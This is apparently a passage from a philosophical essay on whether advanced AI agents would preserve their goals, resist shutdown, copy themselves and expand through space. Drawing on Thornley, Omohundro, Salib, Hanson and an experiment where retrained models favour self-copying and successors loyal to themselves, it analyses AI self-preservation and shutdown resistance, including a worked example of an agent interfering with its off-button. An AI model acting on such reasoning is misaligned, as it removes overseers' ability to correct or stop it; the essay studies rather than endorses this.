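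Southan and his coauthors anticipated an objection of this kind. They answer that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal it will have dropped by the time it fails, because it never fails at a goal it still has. The critic responds that means-rationality is about taking the necessary means to a goal, and an agent can neglect these long before it fails. The critic seems right if Marian's goal is for the wall to be blue. If she has the odder goal of never failing at anything she currently wants, she can achieve it as well by ceasing to want a blue wall as by painting the wall.

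Other participants in the discussion explain the point by looking at how an agent scores its future. Suppose two actions each make ten paperclips today, but one of them also turns the agent into a maker of cakes. An agent that cares only about today's paperclips can choose either. One that adds up paperclips over its whole future will avoid the change. One that scores each day by whatever goal it has that day would like to give itself very easy goals. A commenter cites a result by the computer scientist Tom Everitt and colleagues that an agent will resist changes to its goals if it judges the future by its current goals.

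Southan replied that the paper does not predict what agents will do. He agrees that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it, and denies only that instrumental rationality forbids dropping it. He also finds it plausible that engineers will build AI systems that judge the future by their present goals, but points out that relying on this means assuming more than that the systems are rational. This is a fair limit on the convergence thesis, but it gives little reason to expect that a planner built to bring about a distant result would abandon that goal along the way.

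### Reasons to stay switched on

An agent with a goal that extends into the future has a reason to preserve itself, which includes avoiding shutdown, since it can usually do more for the goal if it is still running. Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, and that surviving can help with one while working against another. The seed-bank machine might want to keep the seeds alive and also to respect its managers' decisions. If the managers decide to switch it off, staying on would serve the first goal but frustrate the second. To predict what an agent will do, one has to know its goals and how much weight each carries.

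The objection is sound, but it applies more to some threats to survival than to others. A machine that respects its managers' decisions has a reason not to deceive them or disable the switch, but it can still want to survive other threats, such as a falling tree. Some goals, such as freeing up the electricity the machine uses, would give it a reason not to survive at all, but these seem rarer.

Thorstad's main concern is whether people could shut down a machine that was about to cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe that killed everyone would badly set back many goals, so an agent with such goals would have a reason to let people stop it. To conclude that the agent would resist, one must also assume that it cares little about human welfare or that its other goals outweigh that concern.

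### Thornley's button

The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) approached the question with a theorem, which Thorstad explains. An agent knows that someone may press a button that will shut it down. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press, or try to cause it. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent. Its preference between two prospects doesn't depend on which others are available. Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better prospect, and it doesn't care if probability shifts between prospects it ranks equally. It plans by predicting its own later choices. Finally, it cares about tampering with the button only because of the consequences.

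Under these conditions, an agent will resist shutdown if it prefers the future it expects if it stays on to the one it expects if it shuts down. If it prefers the second, it will seek shutdown. The proof doesn't need numbers, but an example shows why. Suppose the agent values the future at 10 if it stays on and at 4 if it shuts down. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, there is a 50% chance that someone presses it, so the expected value is 7. Interfering to prevent this lowers the chance to 10% and raises the expected value to 9.4. Trying to have the button pressed raises the chance to 90% and lowers the expected value to 4.6. The agent therefore interferes to prevent shutdown. If the two values were swapped, it would try to have the button pressed.

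We can't infer from the theorem which future an agent will prefer. Thorstad thinks many agents would plausibly expect to do more good by continuing to run. But the seed-bank machine might prefer shutdown if a better machine could replace it, and a machine that had finished its only task might prefer shutdown to save electricity.

Thorstad objects that an artificial agent could prefer to keep running in general but prefer to shut down when people ask it to. His dog, similarly, wants to eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it on request. The agent might treat the request as evidence that something terrible will happen if it continues. It might also care about obeying for its own sake, in which case it does mind whether it tampers with the button, and Thornley's last assumption fails. Both possibilities depend on what the agent wants. An agent whose goals conflict with those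 of the people around it may learn from the request only that they intend to stop it.

Some theorists try to show that a trained agent would probably prefer to stay on. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) assume that training leaves an agent equally likely to have any goal that would have produced perfect behaviour in training. They place the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or move to states that it can revisit repeatedly. For any set of rewards that favours shutdown, they swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of these other states. If the agent is patient enough, the swapped rewards make shutting down a mistake. With many such states, the goals that favour shutdown become a small minority.

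Thorstad finds the assumption of equal likelihood implausible because it would mean that an agent learns nothing from experience about situations it has not met. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. He is right that learned behaviour usually carries over to similar cases. How well it carries over to shutdown depends on how closely training resembled a real shutdown, as he acknowledges when he welcomes proposals to include more shutdown requests in training.

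Thornley's theorem also suggests a way to build an agent that doesn't resist, by giving it no preference between a longer and a shorter life. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose work Thorstad describes, trained agents in small grid worlds to care about how many coins they collect in the time they have, but not about how much time they have. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button because the extra time lets it collect both coins in the world. The neutral agent presses it at random, about half the time, and would do the same if the extra steps offered a thousand coins. Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful, since a longer run is often better. But the agents show that a system can be competent at its task without wanting more time for it.

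### Until the task is done

In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), the engineer Cheng Siong Chin describes a chess-playing machine whose only goal is to win, which gives it a reason to avoid being switched off during the game. Once the game is over, it has no reason to keep running, just as a flight-booking system has none after the passenger lands.

But an agent may keep working on a goal that looks finished. Bostrom applies his point about endless precautions to a machine that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. The machine can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it will keep checking the paperclips indefinitely if nothing else is worth more to it.

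The machine would stop checking whether it had succeeded if each check used up even a little of something it valued. Suppose it begins with a 1% doubt that it has succeeded, and each check halves the doubt. The first check is worth 0.5% of the value of success, and the next three are worth 0.25%, 0.125% and about 0.06%. If each check uses electricity that the machine values at 0.1% of success, it stops after three. A modest goal leads to endless survival only in an agent that has nothing better to do and loses nothing by continuing, and an engineer could give a machine a mild preference for stopping.

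An agent can also want to survive at every moment without wanting to survive forever. Suppose the seed-bank machine cares about each coming year 1% less than the year before it. Everything that happens more than a thousand years from now then makes up only about 0.004% of what it cares about, so it would give up very little today to be safe in the distant future. But when the thousand years have passed, it will care about the century ahead as much as it now cares about this one. Many people, too, would hate to die tomorrow and expect to feel the same next year, but have no particular wish to be alive in the year 50,000.

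### The arithmetic of backups

Suppose a machine wants to last forever. Even if it doesn't age, accidents, violence or disasters can still destroy it, so one might call it quasi-immortal. With a 1% risk of destruction each year, it has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years.

Backups improve these odds enormously. Suppose the machine keeps five copies in different places, each with an independent 0.01 chance of destruction every year, and the survivors replace any losses at the end of the year. The probability that all five fail in the same year is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, so the machine has about a 99.99% chance of lasting a million years. But with any fixed yearly risk, however small, it will eventually perish. Its chance of lasting n years is (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)ⁿ, which is about 37% after ten billion years and one in 22,000 after a hundred billion,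 and approaches zero as n grows.

*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) works out what it would take to do better. Let pₜ be the probability that every copy fails in year t, given that some copy has lasted until then. The probability of surviving forever is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)… Because 1 − p is at most e⁻ᵖ, this product is at most e raised to the power −(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + …). If the yearly risks add up to infinity, the chance of surviving forever is zero. If their sum is finite, then after some year the remaining risks total less than one half. A machine that reaches that year has a better than even chance of never perishing, and it has some chance of reaching it as long as each earlier risk is below one.

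Sandberg and Armstrong show that the machine can keep the sum finite even if the number of copies grows only with the logarithm of time. Suppose it keeps five copies for its first nine years and adds one in year 10, another in year 100, another in year 1,000 and so on. The risks in the first nine years add up to 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Each later period is ten times as long as the one before, but its yearly risk is a hundred times smaller, so its total risk is a tenth as large. The risks for all time add up to 10⁻⁹, so the machine would have at most one chance in a billion of ever perishing. In its trillionth year it would have 17 copies and would need to replace one about every six years.

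The number of copies has to grow fast enough. If the machine adds a copy only each time its age grows a hundredfold, each period contributes the same total risk as the last, so the sum is infinite. In general, if each copy has a yearly risk of μ, the machine's age must grow by a factor of less than 1/μ between additions. Alternatively, the machine could make each copy safer over time. For example, if the risk to a single copy fell in proportion to the square of the machine's age, the machine would have a chance of lasting forever without any backups.

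This depends on the copies failing independently, which Sandberg and Armstrong admit is very hard to arrange. Some dependence does little harm, since eight copies of which four always fail together are as safe as five independent ones. A single cause that can destroy every copy is far worse, such as an unstable star they all orbit or terrorists attracted by a large collection. If such a cause has a one in a million chance of striking each year, it is ten thousand times as likely to destroy the five copies as separate accidents are. Adding copies doesn't reduce this risk, and if the risk never diminishes, the machine is certain to perish eventually.

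The repair system is another shared weakness, since it may fail to notice that a copy has been lost. Sandberg and Armstrong suggest having several independent repair systems, with a further system to replace any that break. But exact copies also share every flaw in their code, so an attacker who can break into one can break into all of them. The machine could protect itself by making the copies different, but it would then be preserving its goals, or a line of successors, rather than the original program.

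Physics also limits the number of copies. No machine can spread faster than light, so the number can grow at most with the cube of time. That is much faster than the required logarithmic growth, but the expansion of the universe will eventually carry the material for further copies out of reach, and matter may not remain stable enough to store information. Long before then, the shared risks would outweigh the minute chance of all the copies failing separately, so a machine that wanted only to survive would gain almost nothing by making another.

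## Would a superintelligence reproduce?

A machine that makes copies only as insurance will stop once it has enough of them. To go on making them it would need a further reason, and whether it has one depends on what exactly it is making. The machine that looks after the Arctic seed bank could do at least four things that people might describe as reproducing:

- Make a backup. The file sits on a disk in another building and does nothing until someone runs it.
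- Run another copy. Two machines now tend the seeds, and both remember everything that happened before the copying.
- Build a different successor, such as a faster system of a new design, and hand the seeds over to it.
- Produce offspring that vary and inherit. The machine makes fifty slightly altered versions of itself, and these make altered versions in their turn, each passing on its own peculiarities.

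When animals reproduce, they create a new individual that resembles its parents, differs from them slightly, and passes on some of those differences. Only the varying offspring are sure to have all four features.

| | New active agent? | Takes after its parent? | Differs from its parent? | Passes differences on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | No | Exactly | No | No |
| Running copy | Yes | Exactly at first, memories included | Only through later experience | Yes, if someone copies it again |
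| Different successor | Yes, though it may replace its maker | As far as its maker arranges | Yes | Only if it builds successors like itself |
| Varying offspring | Yes | Largely | Yes | Yes |

A running copy resembles its parent much more closely than a child does. A pianist's copy could give a concert the same evening, without having to learn scales as the pianist's daughter would. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) points out that copies of an uploaded person would need no upbringing or training, but would start to diverge as soon as their experiences differed. Unlike a grandchild, a copy of a copy would also inherit the first copy's experiences.

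The biologist Richard Dawkins argued that natural selection needs replicators, which are things that copy themselves. Other accounts require only reproduction, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). On either account, selection would have very little effect among exact copies of one machine, because they hardly differ in anything they could pass on.

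### Descendants and workers

A machine has a final goal of reproducing if it wants more agents like itself for their own sake, and an instrumental goal if it wants them to help with a task. It will drop the instrumental goal if it finds a more efficient way to get the task done. Similarly, a farmer may want six children because he loves children or because he needs help with the harvest, and borrowing a combine harvester removes only the second reason.

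Hanson compares an upload deciding whether to copy itself to a person deciding whether to have a child. Both would consider the cost, the life the newcomer could afford, and how much they would value having someone like themselves around. He finds it hard to predict whether uploads would value copies more or less than people now value children. He does expect children to be a poor investment in a world of uploads, since an adult copy can start work at once. Such a society could therefore contain an enormous number of copies and almost no children, although he thinks the wish for children might be among the hardest human values to change.

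### Omohundro's chess robot

Bostrom's list of convergent goals leaves out reproduction, but Omohundro came to include it in his. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he wrote that the drive for self-preservation promotes replication. By 2013, in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, he was listing replication among the universal drives of rational systems, alongside self-protection.

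Omohundro gives the reasoning in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). A robot that wants to win as many chess games as possible against good players has a reason to protect itself, because it can't win games if it is destroyed. Most damage is local, so a robot with copies in several cities would lose much less in a fire. It could also create what he calls proxy agents, which work for its goal without having to be copies of it.

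The copies might also win more games together than one robot could alone, though Omohundro says this depends on exactly how the robot's goal is formulated. If the goal counts every game that any copy wins, two robots with plenty of opponents will win about twice as many as one. The robot could also play against its copies, which would be good players too. If the goal counts only the games that this particular robot wins, its copies' wins add nothing, though it might still want one copy to play against.

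Omohundro adds that a robot with copies would usually still want to preserve itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to its goal than of theirs. A copy would likewise be more certain of its own commitment to chess than of the original's, so each has a reason to keep both running. Copying therefore differs from the replacement that the seed-bank managers offered, which required the machine to give up its own existence and rely entirely on its successor.

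Omohundro's argument therefore gives many agents a reason to want some copies of themselves, but only as a means to other goals. It doesn't establish how many copies they would want, and it assumes that a copy would help the original.

### When the goal says "me"

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues that a copy of an AI would often work for itself rather than for the original. If a machine wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, copying it "simply births a competitor". Two seed-bank machines would likewise become rivals if each wanted to be the keeper. The original and the copy would cooperate if each valued paperclips equally, no matter who made them.

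Salib expects training to usually produce goals that refer to the system itself, because engineers have to reward a system for what it does. A system rewarded whenever anyone in the world made a paperclip would learn very little about making them. This is plausible, but the system may be the only paperclip-maker in its training environment. In that case, "I make more paperclips" and "there are more paperclips" earn the same rewards, so training favours neither goal. The system could end up with the second, which a copy could pursue just as well.

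Copies of a person might not be generous to each other. *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) discusses Sleeping Beauty, a probability puzzle in which an experimenter either duplicates a woman or wakes her twice and makes her forget the first time. It is not obvious that the Monday copy would give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday copy could have three.

An agent could create such a rival by accident. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) describes a program that moves to another computer and fails to delete itself from the old one. In another case, a system running identical code in several places loses the connection between them and becomes two agents. If the original was self-interested, both copies want the same scarce resource for themselves, and neither can perfectly control the other.

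But a program might count every computer running its code as itself, and would then have no conflict with its copies. *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) tested whether changing what a model means by "I" changes its attitude to copying. Hao and Ho made several versions of each of five openly available language models, training each version on 1,200 short dialogues that told it what it was. The dialogues told one version that it was its weights, the numbers inside a model that are set by training. They told others that they were their family of models, their goal, their preferences, or the process running at that moment. The dialogues expressed no wishes and made no value judgements.

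The researchers then asked each version whether to approve making a complete copy of itself in a place that already had enough systems for the work. The original models approved 15% of the time. Approval rose to 53% for the versions that identified with their weights, 45% for preferences, 43% for goals and 42% for the family. Versions that identified with the running process, which a copy cannot share, approved 24% of the time.

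Part of this increase came from the retrained versions being more tolerant of copying in general. The original models never approved a useless copy of an unrelated system, while the retrained versions did so 13% to 29% of the time. The preference for copying themselves over the unrelated system rose modestly, from 15 percentage points in the original models to between 20 and 27 in the versions whose "I" could exist in several places at once.

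Hao and Ho also asked the models to choose how to train a more capable successor. The original models chose to make it follow the human operator 96% of the time. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences instead chose to train it as their own continuation in 43% to 48% of cases. All of these were multiple-choice answers about imaginary situations, and the researchers trained each version only once, so the results are weak evidence of what a model would do if it could really copy itself. But they suggest that a model can come to favour copies without having any task for them, simply because of what it has learned to call itself.

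### How faithful does a copy have to be?

Even if a machine's goal doesn't refer to the machine itself, a copy may not keep that goal. The copy starts out identical, but it keeps learning, and different work may teach it different things. Salib adds that large groups of agents can behave in ways none of their members intended, as corporations and governments do.

A new successor is riskier than an exact copy, because training may give it a different goal from the start. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening locked chests. There were always more chests than keys during training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers moved the AI to a place with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Similarly, a machine that loves bending metal into paperclips might train a successor that finds casting more efficient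 and comes to love casting. The successor would make more paperclips, but without the bending its maker wanted. The maker couldn't count on correcting the successor's goal, since, as Salib observes, the successor would want to preserve it.

This assumes that the maker judges its successor by the maker's current goals, like the agents that resist changes to their goals in Everitt, Filan and colleagues' *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

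Other people can also turn a copy against its maker, so each additional copy has to be guarded. Hanson warns that pirates who stole a single copy of an upload could make millions more and force them to work as slaves. A thief who stole a copy of the seed-bank machine could study it for weaknesses or change its goal.

A simple calculation shows how much these dangers matter. Suppose a faithful copy adds 1 to what the machine values, an unfaithful one destroys 10, and making either costs 0.05. If the copy is faithful with probability q, the expected gain is

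q × 1 − (1 − q) × 10 − 0.05 = 11q − 10.05.

Copying produces an average gain only if q, the machine's confidence in its copy, is greater than 10.05/11, or about 0.914. A machine that is 95% sure of its copy gains 0.40 on average by making it, while one that is 90% sure loses 0.15.

The threshold depends heavily on how much damage an unfaithful copy would do. The machine needs to be just 52.5% sure that a copy would be faithful if an unfaithful one destroys 1 unit, but about 99.1% sure if it destroys 100. The resources needed for copying matter much less. Even if copying required none, the threshold in the original example would fall only from 91.4% to 90.9%. The ease of copying software, which often leads people to expect machines to multiply, therefore gives a machine little reason to copy itself if it could lose a great deal by doing so.

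A second generation is harder to justify. Suppose each act of copying is 95% reliable, and a copy of an unfaithful copy is always unfaithful. The original can be only 90.25% sure that a copy of its copy is faithful, which is below the threshold, so it should make each copy itself and try to stop the copies from making more. But a copy that takes its own faithfulness for granted will be 95% sure that its own copy is faithful, and will think another copy worthwhile. The self-trust Omohundro describes could therefore lead to more copies than the original wanted.

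A machine with a satiable goal, meaning one that limited resources can fully meet, may have no reason to copy itself even when it trusts the copy completely. If one machine can water, warm and catalogue every seed in the bank, a second adds nothing. Whenever a faithful copy would add less than the 0.05 lost by making it, no value of q is high enough to justify copying. The machine may still want protection against accidents, but an inactive backup provides most of that protection and can't develop new interests while stored.

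### One large machine or many small ones

A machine that could use more help might prefer to enlarge itself rather than copy itself. Omohundro argues that a rational system will divide its resources so that a small addition would be equally useful to each of its parts. The same reasoning applies to a new computer, which the chess robot could use either to run a copy or to search further ahead. Copies are better if it has to play a thousand opponents in different places, but a deeper search is better if it has one difficult game to win, since a copy that thinks the same thoughts is little help.

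Salib regards faster hardware as a relatively limited and low-risk way for a machine to improve, because it requires no new training. It still carries some risk, because a human mind running thousands of times faster than normal would find the physical world maddeningly slow and might soon care about different things. A large system spread over several sites could also split into two agents if the sites lost contact.

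Salib concludes that AI systems of roughly human ability would prefer to pause their own improvement until they knew how to give a successor the right goals. He thinks recognising the danger of a successor with the wrong goals is easier than building a better system, which is easier than making that system safe for its maker. He allows that a machine that solved this last problem might gladly let its successor replace it. Hao and Ho note that models already help to build their successors by generating training data and evaluating intermediate versions. These models show no sign of the reluctance Salib predicts, but they work under instruction, and it is unclear whether they have lasting goals that a successor could threaten.

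### Economies of copies

The forecasts with the most copying depend little on a desire for copies. Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would start life without her paintings, husband or job. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. Because the copy could earn a lawyer's wage, it might find life worthwhile even while paying off a loan for its brain and body.

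She can keep agreeing to more copies until competition among them pushes wages down to the lowest level she would accept for another one. Most other lawyers might refuse to make copies, but this would hardly matter. If every copy could pay for one more within a month, one willing lawyer would become a billion in two and a half years.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) extends this to a whole society of emulated brains, or "ems". He expects nearly all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware and utilities once technicians have scanned about a thousand people who can compete for jobs. Most wages would go to the thousand most productive "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. According to Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, these clans might contain billions or even trillions of copies. Most ems would be temporary copies that do a short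 task and then end.

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), the philosopher Carl Shulman argues that competition would favour groups of brain emulations whose members willingly die for the group's aims. Such a group could save the state of an emulated worker at her most alert, run a copy for an hour, delete it, and start a fresh one for the next job. It could try out teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best students. Regular deletion would also keep the copies from drifting away from the group's values. Emulations that cared mainly about themselves would resist this treatment, and in a competitive market they might no longer earn enough to pay for their hardware.

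Some people might accept deletion because they don't see it as death. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives Parfit's replica machine, while slightly fewer thought she dies. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of dying for a country. Shulman also observes that a superorganism could have good reasons to limit its numbers. If it spent a fortune training an exceptional worker, unlimited copying would lower her wages so much that the superorganism couldn't recover the money.

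In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that contracts and property rights could achieve most of the same coordination without such devotion. An em could agree before copying that the copy's life will end when it can no longer pay to keep running. Hanson also thinks that finding and removing differences in values could be expensive, and that a group that keeps restarting from one saved mind would struggle to combine what its copies learn in different jobs. He and Shulman disagree about how copies would cooperate, but both expect a great many of them.

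Hanson's and Shulman's arguments rest mostly on economic premises. Emulated workers must be cheap to copy and run, employers must want more labour, investors must be willing to lend, and governments must not prevent the copying. The arguments assume much less about desire. Hanson told Gizmodo that wages would fall to the cost of hardware and a share of the training, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulated workers to compete for a job. Two willing people in each trade might therefore be enough. Shulman's superorganisms require more, because their members must accept deletion, but they don't need to want descendants either. Hanson even expects that uploads who make copies just because they like having them would multiply at first but lose out later, because they would spend money on copies that don't earn it back.

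Employers and lenders could also choose whom to copy. A critic at Econlib (2016), an economics website, asks why they wouldn't pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics who serve without complaint. The choice would be even easier with machines, because engineers could train a system not to object to being copied or deleted. In a 2010 seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended his argument to intelligent software in general. A company can run a million copies of a program because a million customers will pay for it, whether or not the program has any desires.

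Neither forecast holds under every political arrangement. Hanson says that strong global regulation could prevent the copying, though he thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage. Shulman makes an exception for a singleton able to control the competition. A singleton superintelligence would not need to earn wages or outbid rivals, so it would copy itself only if its goals called for it. It would also have to be very sure the copy was faithful, because an unfaithful one could become a rival.

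## Would it expand through space?

Reproduction and expansion are separate, because a million copies of a machine can run in one building and a single machine can have parts in a hundred star systems. Expansion can mean growth in control, computing resources, population or territory. An agent's control grows when it can decide what happens in more places, even if it doesn't occupy them, as a navy can control a strait where nobody lives. Its computing resources grow when it can do more calculation, which may only require better chips in the same racks. Population grows when there are more agents, and territory grows when they occupy more space.

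Forecasts of machines filling the galaxy usually assume all four kinds of growth, but an argument for one may not support the others. A town that replaces its cottages with towers gains population but no territory. Similarly, the machine that looks after the Arctic seed bank might want to control any asteroid heading for the Earth without wanting to settle on one.

### Why go at all?

Omohundro argues that an agent has a reason to explore space because most resources are there, and more resources help with most goals. It also has a reason to arrive first, because it can then use what it finds for longer and keep others from taking it. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) estimate in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that the planets and similar bodies in a single supercluster of galaxies have about 660 quadrillion times the mass of the Earth.

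Bostrom adds that these resources would take very little effort to acquire. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever material it finds. An agent that launched one successful probe could gradually settle much of the observable universe, provided nobody else was there, so doing this could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were only slightly useful. Waiting would reduce how much the agent could settle, because the accelerating expansion of the universe carries more and more galaxies permanently out of reach.

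This is mainly an argument for controlling matter. It supports a larger population only if the agent's goal requires one. It also assumes Bostrom is right that the agent would have to give up little.

### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) suppose that humanity has "a collective burning desire" to settle the universe, and try to calculate what doing so would require.

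Machines start by mining Mercury with power from one square kilometre of solar panels. They launch the material into orbit around the Sun and turn it into mirrors, which speed up the mining by beaming power back to the mine. Even if each batch takes five years to process, the machines use up the whole planet in about 31 years. By then the mirrors surround the Sun and capture much of its light. Electromagnetic launchers use this energy to fire probes directly at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a device that can build copies of itself and other machines, and most designs also carry a rocket for slowing down. On arrival, the replicator builds its own ring of mirrors and sends probes to the surrounding stars. Two or three generations of replicators could reach nearly every star.

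| Rocket for slowing down | Mass of probe at launch | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Time to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times allow for sending two probes to each galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, because some will hit dust. They also depend on the replicator weighing only 30 grams, a figure Armstrong and Sandberg base partly on acorns, which weigh about a gram and can grow into large trees that use sunlight to make more acorns. With a 500-tonne replicator, as in a detailed 1980 design, the fusion version would need 11,400 years of sunlight instead of six hours.

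They consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the most vulnerable. The number of probes needed per galaxy grows exponentially with the density of dust. At 99% of light speed, about 31 probes must set out for each of the most distant galaxies for one to be likely to arrive. With ten times as much dust, the number would be 31 to the tenth power, or several hundred trillion.

If the calculation is roughly right, a civilisation with the resources of a few stars could start settling the universe using a small share of them. That would make expansion feasible, but an agent with no use for other galaxies would have no reason to devote even six hours of sunlight to reaching them.

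### Four gardeners

Whether an agent has a use for them depends on its goal. Imagine four versions of the seed-bank machine.

The first wants as many living plants as possible. Twice as much matter means twice as many plants, so it would always have a use for another planet. It would even gamble the Earth for a prize of a billion Earths if its chance of winning were better than one in a billion. An agent that believed it had a duty to fill the universe with happy lives would have much the same reason to expand. Expansion is less attractive if the goal requires distant parts of a civilisation to stay in contact. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković point out that our local group of galaxies will be completely separated from its neighbours in about 100 billion years. If knowledge were valuable only when everyone shared it, settling beyond the local group would eventually add little, whereas plants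 grown there would still count towards the first agent's goal.

The second machine's only goal is to keep its 1,000 varieties alive. This goal is satiable, but even with a greenhouse and some backups, the machine could never be quite certain of success, like Bostrom's machine that keeps checking its 32 paperclips. It could therefore go on gathering matter for better telescopes, stronger walls and more backups, each of which would make the seeds slightly safer. Bostrom thinks this could continue indefinitely because resources would keep getting easier to acquire.

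But the benefit falls too. If the existing defences leave one chance in a trillion of losing the collection, a fleet of probes can reduce the danger by at most one in a trillion. If launching the fleet carries a one in a billion chance of creating a machine that attacks the seed bank, it adds a thousand times as much danger as it could remove. Bostrom's argument doesn't apply to a machine that stands to lose by expanding. Engineers could also build a machine that ignores differences in probability below one in a million. The second machine would still have a reason to expand if it faced a serious threat from space, but it would build defences rather than gardens.

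The third machine wants as many plants as possible but discounts the future, caring 1% less about each successive year. A benefit 1,000 years away keeps only about 0.004% of its value. Mirrors that will be ready in 31 years keep 73% of theirs, so the machine might still take Mercury apart. But the Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away. A probe travelling at half the speed of light would take five million years to get there, and everything it could grow would be worth less to the machine than a single seed today.

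Bostrom replies that discounting shrinks the present value of resources gained in the distant future, but it shrinks the present value of the resources used to acquire them by the same factor. Suppose a colony at the frontier can always use one unit of resources to launch a probe that brings in two units ten years later. After discounting, the two units are worth 1.81, so the launch is worthwhile. A launch a million years from now hardly matters to the machine today, but its gain is still worth more than the resources it uses, and the colony will have the same reason to go ahead when the time comes. Discounting therefore rules out sending probes directly to distant galaxies, but it need not stop an expansion in short hops.

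This works only while the delay between each launch and its reward stays short. If the machine cares about plants wherever they grow, a new garden at the frontier counts as soon as it sprouts, but if the harvest has to be brought home, the delay grows with distance. Even at the speed of light, a harvest from 500 light years away would lose more than 99% of its value on the return journey.

The machine might not discount at that rate. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković expect advanced civilisations to discount less than people do, because they would have removed most of the dangers that make the future uncertain. A program could also slow itself down so that it experienced only one year on the way to Andromeda. If it discounted the future by 1% for each year it experienced, the arrival would keep 99% of its value.

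The fourth machine cares only about plants on Earth. Bostrom argues that even an agent like this would have reason to gather resources from elsewhere. It could use them to build defences around the Earth and computers that work out better ways of running it. It could also try to bring matter home. On an optimistic calculation by Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, shipping everything within reach back to our supercluster would use up more than 92% of it as fuel, but what remained would still be about 2,700 times the mass already there. However, the Earth has limited room for plants, and extra defences would eventually add little. The first telescope that watches for asteroids may save everything the machine cares about, but the millionth will probably find nothing new. So the machine would probably want control over its surroundings, but may have little use for a distant galaxy.

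If the fourth machine cared about a group of people instead of a place, its plans would depend on theirs. For example, if it cared about the people of one valley and half of them wanted to move to Mars, it would have a reason to build there.

All four machines would use distant matter if it helped. Others might object to expanding at all, since Bostrom's orthogonality thesis also allows for goals such as leaving nature unspoiled, staying inside the solar system or using as few resources as possible. Developers might include such limits deliberately, because a company that wants help designing bridges doesn't want its machine to dismantle Mercury. It is unclear how common these limits would be, but anyone who forecasts endless expansion has to assume that they are absent or that they fail.

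### Colonies that become rivals

A machine that sends probes to other galaxies is making successors that it will find very hard to supervise. It can inspect a copy in the next building for faults, but if a colony 100 million light years away abandons its goal, the machine will not know for 100 million years.

Goals are more likely to drift on routes that require more copying. If each copy has a 95% chance of preserving the original goal, the chance that a colony still has it falls from 90% after two generations to 0.6% after a hundred short hops from star to star. For this reason, Armstrong and Sandberg think that their plan of firing probes directly at distant galaxies would give goals much less chance to drift. But the plan requires a great many probes, and even if only one colony in a million lost the original goal, settling 116 million galaxies would produce about 116 rivals, each starting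 with its own galaxy.

How much this matters again depends on the goal. The machine that wants plants everywhere would consider 116 lost galaxies a small loss compared with all the others it gained, unless the rivals could attack. The machine that wants only to protect its 1,000 varieties gains almost nothing from the faithful colonies, and the rivals could threaten it. Distance gives it some protection, because the expansion of the universe will eventually make contact with the most distant rivals impossible.

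A civilisation might also expand because it fears rivals. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine one that has no use for the universe but worries that criminals, dissidents or enthusiasts will escape and settle it. It might send out "police probes" to get there first. Two civilisations might both be happy to leave the galaxies empty, yet each might seize them for fear that the other would. Sending police probes would greatly extend a civilisation's control while adding hardly any computing or population. The civilisation would also have to trust the probes more than the people they were meant to stop. A singleton that already controlled everyone at home would need the probes less, though it might still fear rivals from elsewhere.

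### Empires and city-states

The astronomer Ćirković (2008), in *Against the Empire*, argues that advanced civilisations are more likely to be compact "city-states" than "empire-states". A city-state stays in its home system, perhaps with a few neighbouring ones, and concentrates on using what it has efficiently, while an empire-state keeps spreading and using up resources.

Ćirković mainly objects that many futurists explain human expansion by biology and then expect it to continue in beings that are no longer biological. People spread across the Earth partly because natural selection favoured having many children and filling every available niche. An uploaded mind has no genes to pass on and no need for farmland, so he thinks most of the motive for empire would disappear.

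This is a good reason not to project the history of colonisation onto machines. It is a much weaker objection to Omohundro and Bostrom, who don't assume that machines inherit human desires. The machine that wants as many plants as possible could use Mars for more of them, even though it has no ancestors to inherit desires from.

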